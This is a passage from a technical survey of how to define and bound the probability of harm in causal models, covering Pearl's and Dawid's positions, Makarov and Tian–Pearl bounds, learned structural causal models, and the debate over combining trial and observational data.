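*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) argues that when a model leaves nothing out and the outcome is still random, independence is part of what a counterfactual means. Beckers offers this as a compromise in a long dispute between Judea Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid. Pearl holds that outcomes look random only because we don't know the details. He adds a hidden variable to the model that fixes how each person would respond to each action. When the action and outcome are binary, the variable's four values are the four types of patient. Whether a patient was harmed is then a definite fact, though data may not reveal it. Dawid replies that these hidden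 variables often correspond to nothing in the world, in which case the counterfactuals built on them are meaningless.

Beckers accepts Dawid's complaint about the variables but not his conclusion. He considers only models that include every cause of the outcome and whose variables all stand for real properties. The models must also satisfy the Markov condition, which means that once a variable's direct causes are known, nothing else apart from its own effects helps to predict it. The outcome can still be random in such a model. Suppose the model gives a patient a 50% chance of recovery under the default and an 80% chance under the action, and the patient takes the action and dies. The model includes everything about the patient that affects the default outcome, so the 50% already reflects it. The death was the result of chance, and we can't use it to infer how chance would have turned out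 under the default. The probability that the patient would have recovered under the default is therefore still 50%.

Beckers replaces Pearl's single response variable with a separate potential-outcome variable for each combination of causes, and makes these variables independent. The interventional probabilities then determine the joint distribution, so the probability of harm is a single value, 0.1, rather than an interval. He proves that a proposal by Galhotra and Halpern is equivalent. He also finds the same independence assumption in a suggestion Dawid made in 2000, in Robins and Greenland's reply to it, and in a recent example by Gelman and Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. He grants that this agreement does not prove him right.

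Beckers's conditions exclude most of the cases a harm-averse agent would care about. He says his account is useful in practice only where we can establish that a model is complete, and his main examples are systems people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. A clinical trial that records only treatment and recovery is far from complete. If allergy and robustness influence recovery and the model omits them, his argument does not show that Y0 and Y1 are independent.

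Completeness isn't enough either. Beckers discusses a cue ball that strikes two others, each lined up with a pocket. If the model records only that a collision took place, seeing one ball go in still helps to predict whether the other does, because both depend on the cue ball's exact momentum. Measuring the momentum would remove the dependence, but Beckers doubts that such a finer variable is always available, and he says he does not know how to extend his account to models that violate the Markov condition. A patient's two potential outcomes could likewise be linked by a detail of the patient's condition that is finer than anything in the model.

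The identical pills are a problem even when all of Beckers's conditions hold. Suppose recovery is irreducibly random, with a 50% chance under either name. In Beckers's semantics, an outcome stays the same in the counterfactual case if all its causes do. The name on the packet is not a cause of recovery, so the semantics correctly implies that swapping names harms nobody. But if the second pill contains a trace of something that raises the chance of recovery to 50.1%, the choice of pill becomes a cause, the two potential outcomes become independent, and the probability of harm jumps from zero to 0.5 × 0.499, just under 25%. A harm-averse agent would therefore respond strongly to a difference too small for any patient to notice.

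People can disagree about what such a number measures. Beckers calls the independence assumption "an artificial artefact of our representation", a formal tool for making outcomes that never occurred irrelevant. Pearl's other models fit the same data with different amounts of harm. Beckers rejects them because he thinks the dependence they contain has no basis in reality, and doesn't claim that evidence rules them out. Someone who shares Pearl's outlook could reply that the dependence is real and we just haven't found its source. Another possible reply, closer to Dawid's outlook, is that if no fact settles what would have happened to the patient, an agent has no reason to give that outcome extra weight.

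### What could refute each assumption

For treatment 2, monotonicity means that no robust patient is allergic, and independence means that robust patients are exactly as likely to be allergic as anyone else. Monotonicity could hold for a biological reason, such as a gene that protects against both the disease and the allergy. Independence would be a numerical coincidence unless the two traits have entirely separate origins.

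A trial refutes monotonicity in the helpful direction if any recorded group of patients does worse under the action. In the variant above, where recovery among mild cases falls from 80% to 65%, the action must harm at least 15% of that group. No pair of recovery rates can refute independence, since an independent model fits every pair, but further information can. If half of the patients had recovery rates of 95% without the action and 100% with it, and the other half 5% and 60%, the overall rates would again be 50% and 80%, but the action could harm at most 2.5% of people. That would rule out independence in the whole population, which implies 10% are harmed, but not independence within each half.

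Data on people who choose for themselves whether to take the action can refute either assumption. In the running example, monotonicity fails if their overall recovery rate is below 50% or above 80%. Independence in the whole population certainly fails if the rate is below 40% or above 90%, since harm must then exceed the 10% that independence implies. If half of them take the action and their recovery rates with and without it match the trial's, 65% recover overall, and the data are compatible with both assumptions. An agent with λ = 4 would then treat under monotonicity, where the action's value is 0.8 and the default's is 0.5, but not under independence, which lowers the action's value to 0.4.

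## What does a fully specified causal model contribute?

A complete structural causal model gives an agent one figure for harm because its noise terms specify what stays the same about a person when the action changes. The agent therefore doesn't have to choose between monotonicity and independence. But whoever wrote down the noise terms chose what they hold fixed, and a good fit to the data is no evidence for that choice.

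In the running example, this choice selects one of the couplings that would produce the same trial results. Suppose each patient has a noise value u, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and recovers under the default if u is below 0.5. If patients recover under the action when u is below 0.8, harm is zero. If they recover under the action when u is above 0.2 instead, harm is 20%, because patients with u below 0.2 recover only under the default. If recovery under the action depends on a separate, independent noise value, harm is 10%.

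In *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, De Lara and Ganassali (2025) treat a structural model for continuous outcomes as a way of selecting a transport map. A transport map takes each person's outcome under one action to their outcome under the other, turning the first marginal distribution into the second. Infinitely many maps connect any two such distributions, and De Lara and Ganassali call the choice between them untestable.

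### A formula for normal outcomes

Richens and colleagues derive a formula for harm in a common kind of model. The outcome is normally distributed, and the action can change both its mean and its spread:

Y = μ(a) + σ(a) × e

The noise e has a standard normal distribution, and each person has the same value of e whatever the action. Someone who would be one standard deviation below average under the default would therefore also be one standard deviation below average under the action.

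Let utility equal the outcome, and write ΔU for the difference between the two means and Δσ for the difference between the two standard deviations. A person gains ΔU + Δσ × e from the action, and loses if this is negative. Averaging the losses over all values of e gives their Theorem 5, which in terms of the standard normal density φ and cumulative distribution Φ is

E[h] = |Δσ| φ(ΔU/|Δσ|) − ΔU Φ(−ΔU/|Δσ|).

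If the action leaves the spread unchanged, everyone gains or loses the same amount. Expected harm is then zero whenever the action has the higher mean.

The quantity |Δσ| is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's two outcomes. It takes that value only because the two outcomes share the same noise. For any other jointly normal pair, the formula still works if we replace |Δσ| with s, where

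s² = σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁

and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. A trial reveals the two standard deviations, σ₀ and σ₁, but not ρ.

Suppose outcomes have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100 under the default, and a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 200 under the action. Expected harm is then s φ(100/s) − 100 Φ(−100/s), which gives:

| | People keep their rank (ρ = 1) | Outcomes are independent (ρ = 0) | Ranks reverse (ρ = −1) |
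|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard deviation of the difference, s** | 100 | 224 | 300 |
| **Expected harm** | 8 | 48 | 76 |
| **Expected benefit** | 108 | 148 | 176 |
| **Probability of harm** | 16% | 33% | 37% |
| **The agent acts if λ is below** | 12 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

In the left-hand column, each person's outcome under the action is twice their outcome under the default, so the action harms only people whose default outcome is negative. An agent with λ = 3 would act if it believed that people keep their rank and would otherwise stay with the default.

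### Bounds on expected harm and on the probability of harm

The figures of 8 and 76 are the sharp bounds on expected harm, even if we allow joint distributions that are not normal. To see why, pick a level t and count an outcome as a success if it is at least t. Someone who would get 150 under the default and 90 under the action goes from success to failure for every t between 90 and 150, a range as wide as their loss of 60. Adding up over everyone gives

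E[h] = ∫ P(Y0 ≥ t, Y1 < t) dt.

For each t, the expression inside the integral is the probability of harm for a yes-or-no outcome, and the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds apply to it. At every t, this probability is as small as the two marginal distributions allow if people keep their rank, and as large as they allow if ranks reverse. These two couplings therefore give the smallest and largest possible values of the integral. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) covers the general case, in which feasible couplings attain the bounds on the area under the distribution function of the treatment effect. Expected harm is the part of that area below zero.

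The probability of harm behaves differently because it depends on how many people lose, not on how much they lose. Suppose three people would get 1, 2 and 3 under the default, and 0, 1 and 2 in some order under the action. If they keep their ranks, all three lose 1. If the person with 3 drops to 0 and the other two stay the same, the total loss is still 3, but only one person is harmed. If ranks reverse, the total loss is 4 and two people are harmed. Keeping ranks thus gives the smallest total loss and the largest number of people harmed.

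Bounding the probability of harm requires a result that Makarov proved in 1982 for the sum of two random variables. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) restates it for a difference. Let F₀(t) and F₁(t) be the shares of people with outcomes of t or less under the default and under the action. For continuous outcomes, the Makarov bounds on the probability of harm are

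max(0, maxₜ [F₁(t) − F₀(t)]) ≤ P(Y1 < Y0) ≤ 1 − max(0, maxₜ [F₀(t) − F₁(t)]).

In the normal example, the lower bound on the probability of harm comes from an outcome level of about −85. The action leaves 7.7% of people below that level and the default leaves 3.2%, so at least 4.5% must be worse off under the action. The upper bound comes from a level of about 218. The action leaves 46.4% above it and the default leaves 11.9%, so at least 34.5% must gain and at most 65.5% can lose. The probability of harm can therefore be anywhere from 4.5% to 65.5%, whereas it is 16% and 37% under the two couplings that give the extremes of expected harm. An agent that penalises expected harm can use those two couplings, but a regulator that wants to cap the share of people harmed needs the Makarov bounds.

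*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) notes that no single joint distribution attains these bounds at every point. The bounds on expected harm do not have this limitation. The coupling that minimises the share of people who lose anything generally does not minimise the share who lose more than 50, so an agent can't combine the bounds at different sizes of loss into one best-case or worst-case population. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* calls describing the full set of possible effect distributions an open problem.

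Computing the bounds is fairly easy. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) uses exact formulas when outcomes are normally distributed and searches over a grid of levels otherwise. *Path-specific harm decomposition* credits Heckman, Smith and Clements with connecting such bounds to treatment effects, and Fan and Park with showing that the Makarov bounds are sharp for those effects. It adds that researchers have so far applied the Makarov bounds only to a treatment's total effect, not to the harm that passes through one causal path.

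### When people are known to keep their rank

The left-hand column of the normal example describes Alice's investment from the first section, if her software assistant doubles it. Doubling the investment doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of her return. Richens and colleagues obtain the same expected harm for this case, $8.33. (For an assistant that shrinks the investment they give $59.94 times the fraction withdrawn, but this contains a sign error, and their theorem gives $108.33. The assistant's choice doesn't change.)

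We know that ranks are preserved here because we know the mechanism. The market would have moved the same way whether Alice had one share or two, as long as her purchase was too small to affect prices. We could work out the harm of doubling her investment without data on investors who had doubled theirs.

Suppose instead that the same two normal distributions came from the two arms of a drug trial. Because the spreads differ, the drug cannot have the same effect on everyone, but we can't tell from the trial who gains and who loses. The drug might amplify existing differences between patients, so that they keep their rank. Or it might have its worst side effects in patients who would have done best without it, and expected harm could then be as high as 76.

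Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume rank preservation in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*. Among people with the same known characteristics, a person's outcome has the same rank under one action as under the other. This assumption identifies each person's counterfactual outcome without requiring anyone to write down a structural model. In the normal example, someone who gets 150 under the default is at the 69th percentile, so their outcome under the action is the 69th percentile of the action's outcome distribution, which is 300.

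Earlier work assumed that a person's noise is the same under every action and that the outcome always rises with the noise. Wu and colleagues show that rank preservation is weaker, though they say only slightly, since the noise may differ between actions as long as its order doesn't change. They also extend it to tied outcomes with a version of Kendall's rank correlation that corrects for ties. This correlation reaches 1 only if the same people are tied under both actions, so for a yes-or-no outcome, reaching 1 requires equal recovery rates. In the running example, the correlation cannot exceed 0.5.

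When an outcome has several dimensions, people's ranks can be preserved in more than one way. De Lara and Ganassali compare three kinds of map that all agree when the outcome is a single number. The cyclically monotone map also moves outcomes by the smallest total squared distance, under mild conditions. The triangular map matches people on one variable first, then on the next among those who are equal on the first. The third preserves a multivariate version of quantiles.

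The choice can decide whether the action harms a given patient. Suppose a trial measures pain relief and mobility, each with a standard normal distribution in both arms. The two measures are uncorrelated under the default and have a correlation of 0.8 under the action. Consider a patient who would have a pain relief of 1 and a mobility of 0 under the default:

| Map | Pain relief under the action | Mobility under the action | Total |
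|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyclically monotone** | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| **Triangular, pain relief first** | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| **Triangular, mobility first** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

If utility is the sum of the two measures, the patient's utility under the default is 1, so the action benefits them under the first two maps and harms them under the last. Across all patients, expected harm is 0.19 with the cyclically monotone map and 0.36 with either triangular map. The sharp bounds on expected harm don't depend on the choice of map because they need only the distribution of utility under each action.

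### The best dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues apply their theorem to real trial data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose-response model comes from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who pooled five trials in schizoaffective patients. The trials measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which adds up 30 items scored from 1 to 7. At a dose of a milligrams per day, the average improvement over placebo is

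0.937a − 1.156f(a),

where f(a) is a smooth function that bends the curve downwards as the dose rises. The improvement peaks at 10.4 points at a dose of 19.3 mg/day and then declines slightly.

Richens and colleagues turn this curve into a structural model by letting its two coefficients vary, with variances of 0.03 and 0.10. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero. The gain from a dose is then normally distributed around the curve, with standard deviation

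g(a) = √(0.03a² + 0.10f(a)²),

which is 4.0 points at the peak. Harm falls steeply just below the peak, while the average improvement hardly changes. With λ = 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg/day. Richens and colleagues report that an agent could avoid 90% of the harm by giving up 2% of the drug's effect, which by their formula means a dose of about 16.3 mg/day.

The amounts behind these percentages are tiny. At the peak dose, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points, so λ has to be as high as 100 to lower the dose by 2 mg.

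Harm is so small partly because the model puts the rest of the variation between patients into a sample noise term that has the same value for a patient at every dose. However large this term is, it cancels when the formula subtracts one outcome from the other. In the five trials, the standard deviation of patients' changes in score ranged from about 18 to 29 points, far more than the 4.0 points that remain in the calculation.

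If the sample noise instead had a standard deviation of 25 points and took an independent value at each dose, expected harm at the peak dose would be about 9.6 points. Any agent with λ above roughly 1.1 would withhold the drug, so an agent with λ = 100 would give no aripiprazole instead of 17.3 mg/day. We cannot tell from the trials which version is right.

The variation that remains in the model reflects uncertainty about the drug's average effect after five trials, not differences between patients. In Crippa and Orsini's paper, 0.03 and 0.10 are the variances of the estimated coefficients of the average curve. The harm that Richens and colleagues calculate therefore comes mostly from the possibility that the drug is worse than placebo on average. They also assume that the coefficients vary independently, whereas Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05. Including it would reduce the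 standard deviation at the peak from 4.0 to about 1.7 points, and expected harm to less than a billionth of a point. Richens and colleagues show how a harm-averse agent would trade effect against harm if the model were right, but their results aren't evidence about how much aripiprazole harms patients.

### Models learned from data

Researchers can train a neural network to learn the functions of a structural model instead of writing them by hand. The network can match complicated data closely, but researchers must still specify what to hold fixed when the action changes.

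*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) uses one such rule, the Gumbel-max mechanism, for categorical outcomes. Each category's score is the logarithm of its probability under the chosen action plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the category with the highest score is the outcome. To find a counterfactual outcome, one keeps the same random numbers but uses the probabilities under the alternative action.

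With only two categories, this amounts to assuming monotonicity. In the running example, a patient recovers under the default if the random number for recovery is higher than the one for non-recovery. Under the action, recovery is four times as likely as non-recovery, so log 4, or about 1.39, is added to recovery's random number before the two are compared. Everyone who recovers under the default therefore also recovers under the action, and harm is zero under this model. Drawing new Gumbel numbers for each action would fit the same data but give a harm of 10%.

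For continuous outcomes, much of the theory concerns bijective mechanisms, in which each value of the noise produces a different outcome under a given action. The observed outcome therefore determines the person's noise. According to *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023), this class includes several widely used models, such as those in which an action shifts and stretches the noise, as in Theorem 5. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024), a survey, places all the deep learning methods that use explicit, invertible functions in the same class.

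A bijective mechanism alone is not enough to identify harm in a randomised trial. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) gives the criterion that all models that fit the data must recover the same noise, apart from a relabelling of its values. In the normal example, the outcome under the action could be 200 + 200e or 200 − 200e. Both functions are bijective and produce the same distribution. But for a person who gets 400 under the action, e is 1 in one model and −1 in the other, so their outcome under the default would have been 200 or 0. The second model is ruled out if the outcome must rise with the noise under every action, which is the same assumption as rank preservation.

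*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* proves that counterfactuals can be recovered in three causal structures with unobserved confounding. In one of them, researchers have measured variables that account for the confounding, and bijectivity is sufficient if these variables also affect the noise strongly enough. Suppose that e tends to be higher in one group of patients than in another. Under the action, this group should do better than the other if the function is 200 + 200e and worse if it is 200 − 200e, so researchers can use the data to tell which of the two is correct. This inference assumes that the same function holds in both groups, much as the argument from several hospitals assumed that they shared the same transition probabilities.

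These results do not extend to yes-or-no outcomes. With a bijective mechanism, the noise could have only two values, one for recovery and one for non-recovery. If 50% of people had each value, the recovery rate would be 50% under every action, so the model couldn't reproduce the trial's 80%.

Images raise a further difficulty because their noise consists of many numbers. A modeller can often rotate the noise under one action and not the other without changing the distribution of outcomes under either, so many bijective models fit the data. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, choose the mechanism that moves the noise to the outcomes with the smallest average squared distance. They prove that, under regularity conditions, this mechanism is unique and preserves rank in a generalised sense. Its counterfactuals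 are correct only if the real mechanism has the assumed form.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on ellipses, for which they knew the true counterfactuals. Given one point on an ellipse, the model had to work out where the point would have been at every other angle. The average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier flow-based model in the same unconfounded setting. They then trained it on chest X-rays to show how an image would look if the patient's age, sex, race or disease status were different. Without true counterfactuals to compare with, they checked three properties:

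- composition, meaning that an intervention that changes nothing leaves the image as it was;
- effectiveness, meaning that the new image shows the changed attribute;
- reversibility, meaning that undoing the change brings back the original image.

The new method did better than earlier ones overall, but the authors warn that these measures "alone do not imply identification". In the normal example, for instance, a model that reverses everyone's rank would pass all three checks perfectly. It leaves outcomes unchanged if the action stays the same, gives the correct distribution when the action changes, and returns each person to their original outcome when the change is undone. Its expected harm is 76, compared with 8 for the rank-preserving model, which also passes.

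Researchers disagree about how far to trust such models. Richens and colleagues say that even without perfect knowledge of the structural model, deep learning systems can make counterfactual inferences good enough to support decisions. For example, they suggest using a deep structural model to generate the brain scan that a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease. A second model would predict the patient's future health from the real scan and from the generated one, and the difference between the predictions would measure the harm from the disease. For treatment over time, they would use a structural model learned from patients with depression and subtract λ times the harm of each step from a learning agent's reward.

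De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues are much more sceptical. They say that many deep structural models lack any argument for identification and so cannot support causal claims. Their 2025 critique, which Glocker co-wrote, counts among these a 2020 model by Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker that Richens and colleagues had cited as promising.

### Simulators that record their noise

A programmer can measure harm directly in a simulation, but the answer depends on how the program uses random numbers. If it draws one number per patient and compares it with the recovery rate for the chosen action, harm in the running example is zero. If it draws a separate number for each action, harm is 10%. A programmer could easily choose between these methods for convenience.

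Running a simulator twice from the same random seed doesn't always keep a patient's noise the same. If the code draws an extra number for treated patients to decide whether they have a side effect, every later draw shifts by one place. The number that determined a patient's recovery in the untreated run is then used for a different event in the treated run. The two outcomes become nearly independent, and the simulator reports harm that comes only from the order of the draws. To avoid this, the programmer has to store a separate noise value for each of the patient's events and reuse it in both runs.

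When an agent acts only inside a game or a simulated training environment, the program's rules determine what would have happened, so the measured harm is exact. A simulator of real patients is only as reliable as its assumptions about which influences stay the same when the treatment changes, and calibrating it to a trial doesn't test those assumptions.

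## What do observational data add to a trial?

Outside trials, people choose treatments partly for reasons related to how they will respond. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) describes Ann, who has a headache and decides to take aspirin. An onlooker who knows only her decision can infer that the headache is probably bad, so her chances of recovery are probably below average with or without the aspirin. Ann learns nothing from her decision, because she already knew how bad the headache was.

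If the people who take a treatment were sicker to begin with than those who decline it, comparing the two groups gives a misleading estimate of the effect. Randomisation solves this problem by overriding everyone's choice, but it also removes the information those choices would have revealed. An agent that also has observational data, meaning records of people who chose for themselves, can recover some of this information.

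Observational data limit the probability of harm even without a trial. Let X be 1 if a person chooses the action and 0 if they choose the default, and let Y be the outcome that follows. Someone who takes the action and recovers cannot be a person whom the action harms. Neither can someone who chooses the default and fails to recover, because the action can harm only people who would do well under the default. That leaves the people who took the action and did not recover, and those who chose the default and did, so

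P(Y0=1, Y1=0) ≤ P(X=1, Y=0) + P(X=0, Y=1).

*Personalized and Situation-Specific Decision Making* (Mueller, 2025) gives a case in which half of people choose a treatment and 90% of them recover, compared with 10% of those who decline it. The treatment can harm only the 5% of people who would take it and not recover and the 5% who would decline it and recover, so it harms at most 10% of people, whatever its average effect. This limit is low when nearly everyone who takes the treatment recovers and nearly everyone who declines it does not.

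### Dividing people by what they would choose

Tian and Pearl also used linear programming to combine trial and observational data, with eight unknown probabilities, one for each combination of a person's two potential outcomes and their choice. We can derive the same bounds more simply by dividing the population into people who would choose the action if left to themselves and those who would choose the default. Trial participants also belong to these groups, even though they did not choose what they received in the trial.

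For people who choose the action, the observational data show how many recover under it. To find how many of them would recover under the default, we subtract. The trial gives the share of the whole population who recover under the default, and the observational data give the share who choose the default and recover. Any remaining recoveries must belong to people who would have chosen the action. The same reasoning works for the other group:

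P(Y0=1, X=1) = P(Y0=1) − P(X=0, Y=1)

P(Y1=1, X=0) = P(Y1=1) − P(X=1, Y=1)

We now know the recovery rates under both actions in each group, so we can apply the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds to each group separately and add the results. That gives the Tian–Pearl bounds. The probability of harm is at least the largest of

- 0
- P(Y0=1) − P(Y1=1)
- P(Y0=1) − P(Y=1)
- P(Y=1) − P(Y1=1)

and at most the smallest of

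- P(Y0=1)
- P(Y1=0)
- P(X=0, Y=1) + P(X=1, Y=0)
- P(Y0=1) − P(Y1=1) + P(X=1, Y=1) + P(X=0, Y=0).

The top two entries in each list come from the trial alone, and the bottom two need observational data. Tian and Pearl state the bounds for benefit, and swapping the two actions gives the bounds for harm. The bounds are sharp, and the two lower limits added by the observational data are the same gaps that measure how badly monotonicity fails.

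Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain the lower limits intuitively. If another way of allocating treatment produces more recoveries than giving everyone the action, the extra recoveries must come from people who recover under the default and would not have recovered under the action. The difference between the two recovery rates is therefore a lower limit on harm. A trial shows the recovery rate under one alternative, giving everyone the default, and observational data show it under another, letting people choose. Comparing free choice with giving everyone the default yields the remaining limit in the same way.

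Observational data add no information when people's choices are unrelated to their prospects. Suppose half of the people in the running example choose the action, and 80% of them recover, compared with 50% of the others. These recovery rates match the trial's, so harm can still be anywhere between 0 and 20%.

Even informative choices don't always narrow the limits. The lower limit rises only if the action does better than the default on average in one group and worse in the other. The upper limit falls only if recoveries under the default are rarer than failures under the action in one group and more common in the other.

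### Three sets of records for the same trial

Consider three observational datasets that are all compatible with the running trial, in which 50% recover under the default and 80% under the action. In dataset A, 60% of people choose the action and all of them recover, while everyone else dies. In dataset B, half choose the action and all of them recover, as do 80% of the rest. In dataset C, half choose the action and everybody recovers. The calculations are:

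| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose the action** | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| **Their recovery rate under the action** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Their recovery rate under the default (by subtraction)** | 83% | 20% | 0% |
| **Choose the default** | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| **Their recovery rate under the default** | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| **Their recovery rate under the action (by subtraction)** | 50% | 60% | 60% |
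| **Probability of harm** | 0% | 10% to 20% | 20% |
| **Recovery rate if people choose** | 60% | 90% | 100% |

The probability of harm in dataset A is exactly zero. A harmed person is one who would recover under the default but not under the action. Everyone who chooses the action recovers under it, and nobody who chooses the default recovers under it, so neither group includes a harmed person. The trial puts the average effect of the action at 30 percentage points, whereas someone who had only the observational data might compare the two groups and conclude that the action raises recovery from 0 to 100%. Although this direct comparison can't be used to estimate the average effect, the observational data and the trial together determine the probability of harm.

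In dataset C, everyone who chooses the default recovers, but only 60% of them would recover under the action. The action would therefore harm 40% of this group, or 20% of the population, and it can harm nobody in the other group. In dataset B, 80% of people who choose the default recover, but only 60% of them would recover under the action. The action would therefore harm at least 20% of this group and at most 40%, the proportion who would not recover under it, which is 10% to 20% of the population. Datasets B and C also fail the monotonicity test, because more people recover when they choose for themselves than in either trial arm.

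These numbers would be useful to an agent that had to give everyone the same treatment. In dataset A, it would choose the action over the default at any λ, but in dataset C it would do so only if λ were below 1.5. In dataset B, the threshold for λ could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.

If the agent can let people choose, though, the problem is simpler. In dataset B, 90% recover when people choose, compared with 80% when everyone gets the action. In dataset C, the figures are 100% and 80%. Comparing these recovery rates is enough to show that choice is better, without estimating any counterfactual. Harm aversion would not change that conclusion, because everyone who chose the action in these two datasets recovered, so the action harmed none of them. In dataset A, people choose badly and only 60% recover. There the agent should give everyone the action, which raises recovery to 80% and harms nobody.

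### When someone has chosen the action and died

For a patient who chose the treatment and then died, the review board can learn nothing from a trial alone about whether the treatment was to blame. Observational data restore some limits. Looking only at people who chose the action, and dividing by the share who chose it and did not recover, gives

max(0, P(Y0=1) − P(Y=1)) / P(X=1, Y=0) ≤ P(Y0=1 | X=1, Y=0) ≤ min(1, [P(Y0=1) − P(X=0, Y=1)] / P(X=1, Y=0)).

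These limits produced the 21% and 64% in the earlier example of the man who sued over his antidepressant. Dawid and colleagues point out that the calculation needs only the trial arm in which nobody received the treatment, because the observational data already show what happened to people who chose it.

They also give an example in which the answer becomes certain, though it concerns a cure rather than a harm. In a trial of aspirin, 30% of people recover from a headache with it and 12% without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. If her decision to take it was unrelated to whether she would recover with or without it, the trial implies a probability of at least 60% that the aspirin cured her. But if observational data show that 12% of all people go without aspirin and recover, they must be all the people who would recover without it, because the trial puts that share at 12% too. Nobody who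 chooses aspirin would then have recovered anyway, so the aspirin must have cured Ann.

### Mueller and Pearl's men and women

The best-known argument for combining the two kinds of data comes from Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*. They imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, about 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, and the figures for men and women are nearly identical. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose to take the drug, but the results differ:

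| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival among those who take the drug** | 27% | 70% |
| **Their survival without it (by subtraction)** | 0% | 0% |
| **Survival among those who decline the drug** | 70% | 70% |
| **Their survival with it (by subtraction)** | 100% | 0% |
| **Probability of benefit** | 28% | 49% |
| **Probability of harm** | 0% | 21% |

(The figure of 100% depends on women's survival with the drug in the trial being 48.9% before rounding.)

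From the trial alone, harm (death caused by the drug) could be anywhere from 0 to 21% for either sex. Adding the observational data narrows this to 0 for women and 21% for men. A doctor who looked only at the average treatment effect would see a gain of 28 percentage points for both sexes and treat them alike. Mueller and Pearl conclude that combining experimental and observational studies leads to better decisions about individuals than experiments alone.

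The example depends on patients choosing treatment in unusual ways. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, note that every man who declines the drug would have died if he had taken it, and every man who takes it would have died without it. They describe such patients as "exceptionally adept" at avoiding treatments that would certainly kill them. The women choose much less well, since all those who decline the drug would survive if they took it, and 30% of them die because they decline it.

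### Using the intended choice without counterfactuals

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* rejects Mueller and Pearl's approach as "dangerously misguided". It treats the choice a person would make as one more characteristic, like age or sex, and reworks the example on that basis. The subtraction above gives survival rates with and without the drug, both for people who would choose it and for people who would not. A doctor who knows which group a patient belongs to can compare that group's two rates.

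Men who would choose the drug have a 70% chance of survival with it and none without it. Men who would decline it have no chance of survival with it and a 70% chance without it. The doctor should therefore give each man the treatment he would have chosen, so that 70% of men survive, compared with 49% if all of them took the drug. Women do better with the drug whichever treatment they would have chosen. The doctor should therefore give it to all of them, so that 49% survive, compared with 40% if they decide for themselves. To make these decisions, the doctor doesn't need to know how a patient's outcome with the drug is related to the same patient's outcome without it.

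Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) similarly propose that an action causes interventionist harm if it gives a worse expected outcome than the alternative among people who share the patient's relevant features. The patient's intended choice can be one of these features. Because this kind of harm concerns averages, a randomised experiment can in principle measure it. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that, for an agent that uses only such averages, observational data improve the expected outcome if and only if the data raise the lower limit on counterfactual harm. Both happen when the action helps one group on average and hurts the other, as in datasets B and C. In dataset A, the lower limit stays at zero, and knowing what people would choose doesn't change what the agent should give them.

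Mueller and Pearl replied that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". They used the men in their example to argue that an analysis of averages would miss a harmful treatment. In their rejoinder, Sarvet and Stensrud answered that Mueller and Pearl had used the observational data only in the counterfactual analysis. An analysis of averages that uses these data also finds the harm. Among men who would decline the drug, taking it raises the death rate by 70 percentage points.

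The rejoinder proves that this agreement holds in general. If trial and observational data can properly be combined, they imply some counterfactual harm if and only if the action does worse on average than the default among people who would choose the action or among people who would not. This is because the lower bound on harm is the sum of one term for each group, and a group's term is positive only if the action lowers that group's recovery rate.

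Sarvet and Stensrud are right about the example, but their theorem concerns only whether the data reveal any harm, and a harm-averse agent also needs to know how much there is. In the uninformative records from earlier, 80% of people who chose the action recovered, and 50% of the others did. The action raises recovery by 30 points in both groups, so neither analysis detects harm. Yet the action may harm up to 20% of people, and an agent with λ = 2 would withhold it if the true figure were above 15%. If this agent used Sarvet and Stensrud's comparison of averages, it would treat everyone. The theorem does not address whether an agent should care about the difference.

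When the combined data give an exact probability of harm, an agent that knows people's intended choices doesn't need it. The rejoinder cites a result from Dawid and Senn that the probability is exact only if, in each group of people with the same intended choice, at least one of the two actions leads to the same outcome for everyone. If everyone in a group recovers under the action, or nobody recovers under the default, the action cannot harm that group. If nobody recovers under the action, or everyone recovers under the default, it cannot help that group. The agent therefore never has to trade benefit against harm within a group, and its choice is the same for any λ ≥ 0. Datasets A and C and both of Mueller and Pearl's tables meet this condition. In dataset B, some people who would choose the default recover and others don't under either action, and the probability of harm remains a range.

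To use this method, the agent has to find out what each person would choose. A doctor could ask, but would have to do so before giving any advice, because the records describe choices people made without advice. Patients may also answer differently if they know their answer will determine their treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud note that trials rarely record which treatment participants would have wanted, although a few special designs do. If investigators asked all participants in a trial this question before randomising them, they could measure every recovery rate in the tables above without outside records or subtraction.

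### When observational data are worth collecting

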